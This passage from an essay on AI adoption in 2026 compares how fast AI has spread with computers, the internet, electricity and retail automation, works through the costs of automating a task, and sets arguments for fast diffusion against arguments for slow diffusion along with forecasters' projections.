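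Some estimates are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the data come from Ramp, which handles other firms' spending, and they cover only businesses in Ramp's records, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Firms that pay their bills through a technology start-up are probably keener on AI than most.

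### Workers are ahead of their employers

By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs, more than double the share of firms that used any AI. Part of this gap arises because the share of firms counts small and large firms equally. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. A survey of executives that weighted each firm by its number of employees found that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. The Census figure at about the same time was 18% of firms.

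The rest of the gap is real, because some workers use AI that their employers have not adopted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds this in some firms, and also finds firms that have adopted AI but whose workers don't use it in their tasks.

Most use is also light. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

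In the Census paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, while distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. Most retail automation belongs to those three areas, which may help to explain why retailers are behind. Two-thirds of the firms used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

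### Faster than computers, depending on the clock

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by counting the years from the first usable product. For AI they choose GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019, and for personal computers they choose the Apple II and its rivals of 1977. They also date the technical breakthrough and the product that became a mass standard, so the comparison can start from any of three points. The table shows how long AI took to reach 45% of workers and how long computers took to reach 46%, which they did in 1993.

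| Clock starts at | AI | Computers | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (AlexNet, 2012; microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 years | 22 years | 1.6 times as fast |
| First usable product (GPT-2, 2019; Apple II, 1977) | about 7 years | 16 years | 2.2 times as fast |
| Mass standard (ChatGPT, 2022; IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 years | 12 years | 3.4 times as fast |

AI is faster in every row, but its lead more than doubles from the first row to the last. Mixing rows can widen the lead further. For example, counting AI from ChatGPT and personal computers from the Apple II makes AI 4.6 times as fast.

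AI has also spread faster at work than the internet did, if the count starts with ChatGPT. Esposito and Zhang prefer to start with GPT-2, which they treat as the first usable product. That puts AI only about level with the internet, which 42% of employed Americans used at work in 2001, six years after it opened to business. ChatGPT is the fairer starting point for most office work, because GPT-2 wrote rambling text and hardly anyone could do a job with it.

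Electricity spread more slowly than any of them. Electric motors supplied a tenth of the power in American factories eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896. But that is a share of power, and a factory with one small motor added almost nothing to it. AI's 45% is a share of users, so a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts fully. AI would look much more like electricity if it were measured by its share of working hours.

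### Which causes of delay remain?

The answer depends on the kind of AI. The table separates chatbots and other software that helps employees, agents that carry out a series of steps for a firm (such as checking a complaint and issuing a refund), and robots.

| Cause of delay in retail | AI software | AI agents | Robots run by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Mostly gone | Mostly gone, but running costs can be high | Remains |
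| Installation at each site | Mostly gone | Connection to each computer system instead | Remains |
| Losses from misuse and error | Small if staff check the results | Large | Large |
| Customers who must cooperate | Rarely matters | Matters when it deals with the public | Matters in shops, not in warehouses |
| Redesign of work | Needed for the larger gains | Needed from the start | Needed from the start |
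| Cheaper alternatives | Matter | Matter | Matter a great deal |

**Equipment.** A firm that tries a chatbot and dislikes it loses a few months' subscription, whereas Kroger took a charge of $2.6 billion. The firm also avoids the problem of a half-empty warehouse, because a supplier that charges by use will charge about half as much for half the work. Other people pay for the data centres that hold the equipment. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang. If those investors later insist on a return, prices could rise and some uses would stop being worthwhile. Higher prices would affect agents more than chatbots because each extra step costs money. In the KPMG survey, half of firms had already cut back agents that cost more than they were worth. Firms that use robots, however, still have to buy one for every place that needs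 one, whatever software runs it.

A chain with 2,000 shops can install an AI tool for all its managers on the same day. An agent takes longer because someone has to connect it to the systems for orders, payments and customer records and decide what it may do in each, but the chain has to do this only once per system rather than at every shop. A robot needs space, maintenance and trained staff at every site, and it may be unable to handle an ordinary product, as Walmart found with big bags of dog food.

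**Losses.** Self-checkout lost money because nobody watched each transaction closely. When an employee reads an AI system's draft before sending it, the check mainly takes the employee's time. Agents remove that check. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and saves $3 of staff time on each, for a total of $30,000. If it wrongly pays out $50 on 1% of them, the firm loses $5,000 and still saves $25,000. At 6%, the errors cancel the whole saving. The firm may not know its error rate, just as retailers installed self-checkout for years without measuring their losses. Customers who find a way to trick the agent can also repeat it far faster than a shoplifter can steal from a store. Firms seem to understand the danger. They use AI less in legal and compliance work, where mistakes can be very expensive, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily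 but unevenly* (2026).

Customers never deal with most office software, but they do deal with voice ordering and with agents that answer complaints, so the arguments over self-checkout are likely to return there. A firm's own workers also have to cooperate, and so far they have been more willing than shoppers were. They may become less willing if they come to expect job cuts, as executives already do. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms over the next three years, while executives expected it to reduce employment.

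The retail evidence on redesigning work carries over best to AI. Electric motors brought their largest gains after factories changed their layouts to suit them, but most firms that use AI have made no changes to their operations, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. American cities kept most of the successful changes to letters they already sent and dropped most of the letters that needed a new routine. Adding an AI button to a program that staff already use is like changing an existing letter, while having an agent take over a process is like adding a letter that needs a new routine.

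Walmart gave up its shelf robots in favor of employees who were already walking the aisles. A firm can likewise choose a spreadsheet, a form letter or an ordinary program that gives the same answer every time over an AI tool. It can also do nothing, since the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. But if a firm switches to a cheaper AI model, the first supplier loses a customer and the technology still spreads. Robots face the strongest competition, because people can already do physical work without new equipment and can move to another task when they finish.

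### When is a task worth automating?

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere estimated the cost barrier for tasks that a computer could do by analysing images, such as checking products for faults. They compared the cost of building and running a system for each task with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, American firms would have saved money by automating only 23% of this work, measured by wages.

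Their best-known example is a hypothetical bakery where five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients and bread. A camera system that did all the checking would save $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that even if costs halved every year, half of such tasks would not be worth automating until 2026. They added that a system could be worthwhile if a supplier sold it to many firms, because each would pay only a small part of the development cost.

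General-purpose models have since done much of this. They can interpret photographs without a firm having to train its own system, so the largest cost in the bakery example is now much smaller. If inspecting a photograph cost one cent, a bakery that checked 200 a day for 300 days a year would pay $600 a year. The 23% figure is therefore too old to use as an estimate for 2026.

The bakery still might not save anything, because a baker who takes a loaf out of the oven sees it anyway, and freeing 6% of each person's day doesn't let the bakery employ four people instead of five. Drive-through restaurants have the same problem with the minutes that voice ordering saves.

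Esposito and Zhang's model of automation shows what else keeps costs up. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing, checking and correction together cost less than having a person do it. For a task that takes a person one hour, the condition is

C + wv < w

where C is the cost of computing, including failed attempts, w is the hourly wage, and v is the number of hours a person spends checking and correcting the result. The next table applies it to a worker who earns $30 an hour, with invented costs.

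| Computing | Checking and correcting | Total with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 40 minutes ($20) | $32 | −$2 |
| $3 | 40 minutes ($20) | $23 | $7 |
| Free | 40 minutes ($20) | $20 | $10 |
| $12 | 10 minutes ($5) | $17 | $13 |

Making computing free would save less than using a model that needed only ten minutes of checking. The warehouse robots had a similar limit, since faster picking helped less than extra orders did. Cheaper AI will therefore speed up adoption only until checking becomes the main cost. After that, adoption will speed up further only if the models become more reliable.

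*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied how firms and developers used Anthropic's models through their own programs. The most common tasks tended to be more expensive than the rare ones, so price didn't seem to matter much to these customers. But the data cover only paying customers, so they leave out any firm that found the models too expensive, or too unreliable to be worth checking.

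### The case for a fast spread

Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, expects AI to spread quickly. So does Patel, who does not run such a company. Appel and colleagues, who wrote their report for Amodei's company, give three reasons AI has spread quickly so far: it is useful for many things, it runs on computers that firms already own, and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Supermarket scanners had none of these advantages in 1976.

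Workers can also start using AI before their employers adopt it. An office worker can open a chatbot in a browser, whereas a cashier could not have brought a scanner to work. A manager then has to decide what to do about a tool that many of the staff already know how to use, which is much easier than deciding whether to buy an unfamiliar machine.

AI can also improve after a firm has bought it. A shop that wanted a better scanner had to replace the old one, but an AI supplier can update a model for all its customers overnight. Appel and colleagues found that between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which people handed a whole task to Anthropic's model Claude rose from 27% to 39%. They couldn't tell how much of this came from better models and how much from users learning to trust them. Either would help AI spread within a firm without another purchase.

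The most distinctive argument is that AI can help install itself. Much of the work of connecting an agent to a firm's systems is programming, and coding was already the most common use of Claude in 2025, at 36% of conversations. Patel goes further and imagines an AI worker that could read all of a company's files and messages in minutes, while a new employee would need months to learn the same things. Retail automation has no equivalent, since a warehouse robot can't design the next warehouse.

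New firms may matter as well, because they have no old routines to change. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the creation of new firms rose by 10% to 20% in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. If these firms take customers from older ones, AI can spread through the economy even if the older firms never reorganise. Evidence from the computer age partly supports this, but suggests the process could be slow. After 20 years, in 1998, firms that had first hired employees in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs.

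### The case for a slow one

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and institutions determine how fast AI spreads, and they expect the longest delays, often decades, where mistakes are dangerous. One example in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is a tool that the medical software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. There seems to be a similar gap between demonstrations and live shops in retail, although a shop can tolerate a few scanning errors.

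In their November 2026 update of the argument, Kapoor and colleagues call the opposing view "technological determinism", the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would overcome every obstacle. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug still needs years of clinical trials. They also mention self-driving cars, which people resist and delay even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

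Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the obstacles are permanent, however. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they want to know whether regulators could make drug testing faster. Their 2025 forecast of slow change therefore partly assumes slow reform, and AI would spread sooner than they expected if governments and firms changed their rules quickly.

Those who expect AI to spread fast can argue that medicine and driving are poor guides to the rest of the economy, because no regulator has to approve a marketing plan or a spreadsheet, and a bad draft rarely hurts anyone. This argument is good for software that helps employees but weaker for agents. A firm that lets an agent spend money or sign contracts has to answer for what the agent does, even if no law requires approval in advance.

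People who side with Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong reply to the argument from workers' enthusiasm. Very little has changed at workers' firms, even if four in ten people use AI at work. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

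They can also point out that writing code is only part of integration. Somebody still has to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes and persuade managers to give up the old process. Even Appel and colleagues concede that AI often lacks the background information it needs for complex work, and that collecting this information may require costly changes to a firm's data and organisation. An AI can't find information in a firm's files if nobody has written it down. For example, an experienced warehouse manager may know which supplier always delivers late without having recorded it.

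The employment figures don't settle the dispute, though. Esposito and Zhang used their model to simulate a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency. If every firm benefited at once, working hours would fall by 4.6% almost immediately, and nothing like that has happened. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than 0.23%, which is too little to notice in the data. The current figures are therefore consistent both with AI spreading quickly by historical standards and with AI having no effect at all.

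The two sides also disagree about what counts as a delay. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Patel would call that a lack of ability rather than slow diffusion, and would expect the delay to vanish once the models improve. The retail evidence supports Patel in one case, since McDonald's returned to voice ordering within two years because the software had improved. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor in most of the others, where the machine did its job but the shop still couldn't make it profitable.

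### What forecasters expect

Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well over short periods. Allen reports that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share matched that by the end of June. The following winter, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, on the broader question. It reached that level in August 2026, about a month late, and has kept rising. Both predictions were more accurate than RBR's forecasts for self-checkout, though it is much easier to forecast six months ahead than six years.

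The Census figures also allow a rough projection. The share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, or 8.3 points a year. At that pace, half of firms would be using it by late 2029. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% puts the date at about the end of 2028. That would be six or seven years after ChatGPT's release, whereas scanners took 11 to 15 years to reach half of supermarkets. But the Census counts a firm as a user if it used AI at all in the past two weeks, and similar projections for self-checkout were badly wrong.

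Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have modest effects over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. They may be repeating the mistake RBR made in 2015, when it forecast that slow recent growth would continue. Or their forecasts may be accurate because they know their own firms.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists and other experts. In results published in late 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours in 2030. If the share was 3.5% in 2024, the top of the range Narayanan gave, it would have to grow by about 31% a year. The number of workers using AI grew at almost exactly that rate in the year to November 2025, so the forecast could be met without faster growth, as long as growth didn't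 slow over the six years. The same experts expected driverless cars to make about 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, which would be a very fast rollout for a technology that requires building each car.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions were nearly the same, and most of the 69-year gap probably came from asking about occupations instead of tasks, so it is weak evidence of a lag in deployment. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but respondents were asked to consider whether machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, not whether firms would adopt them.
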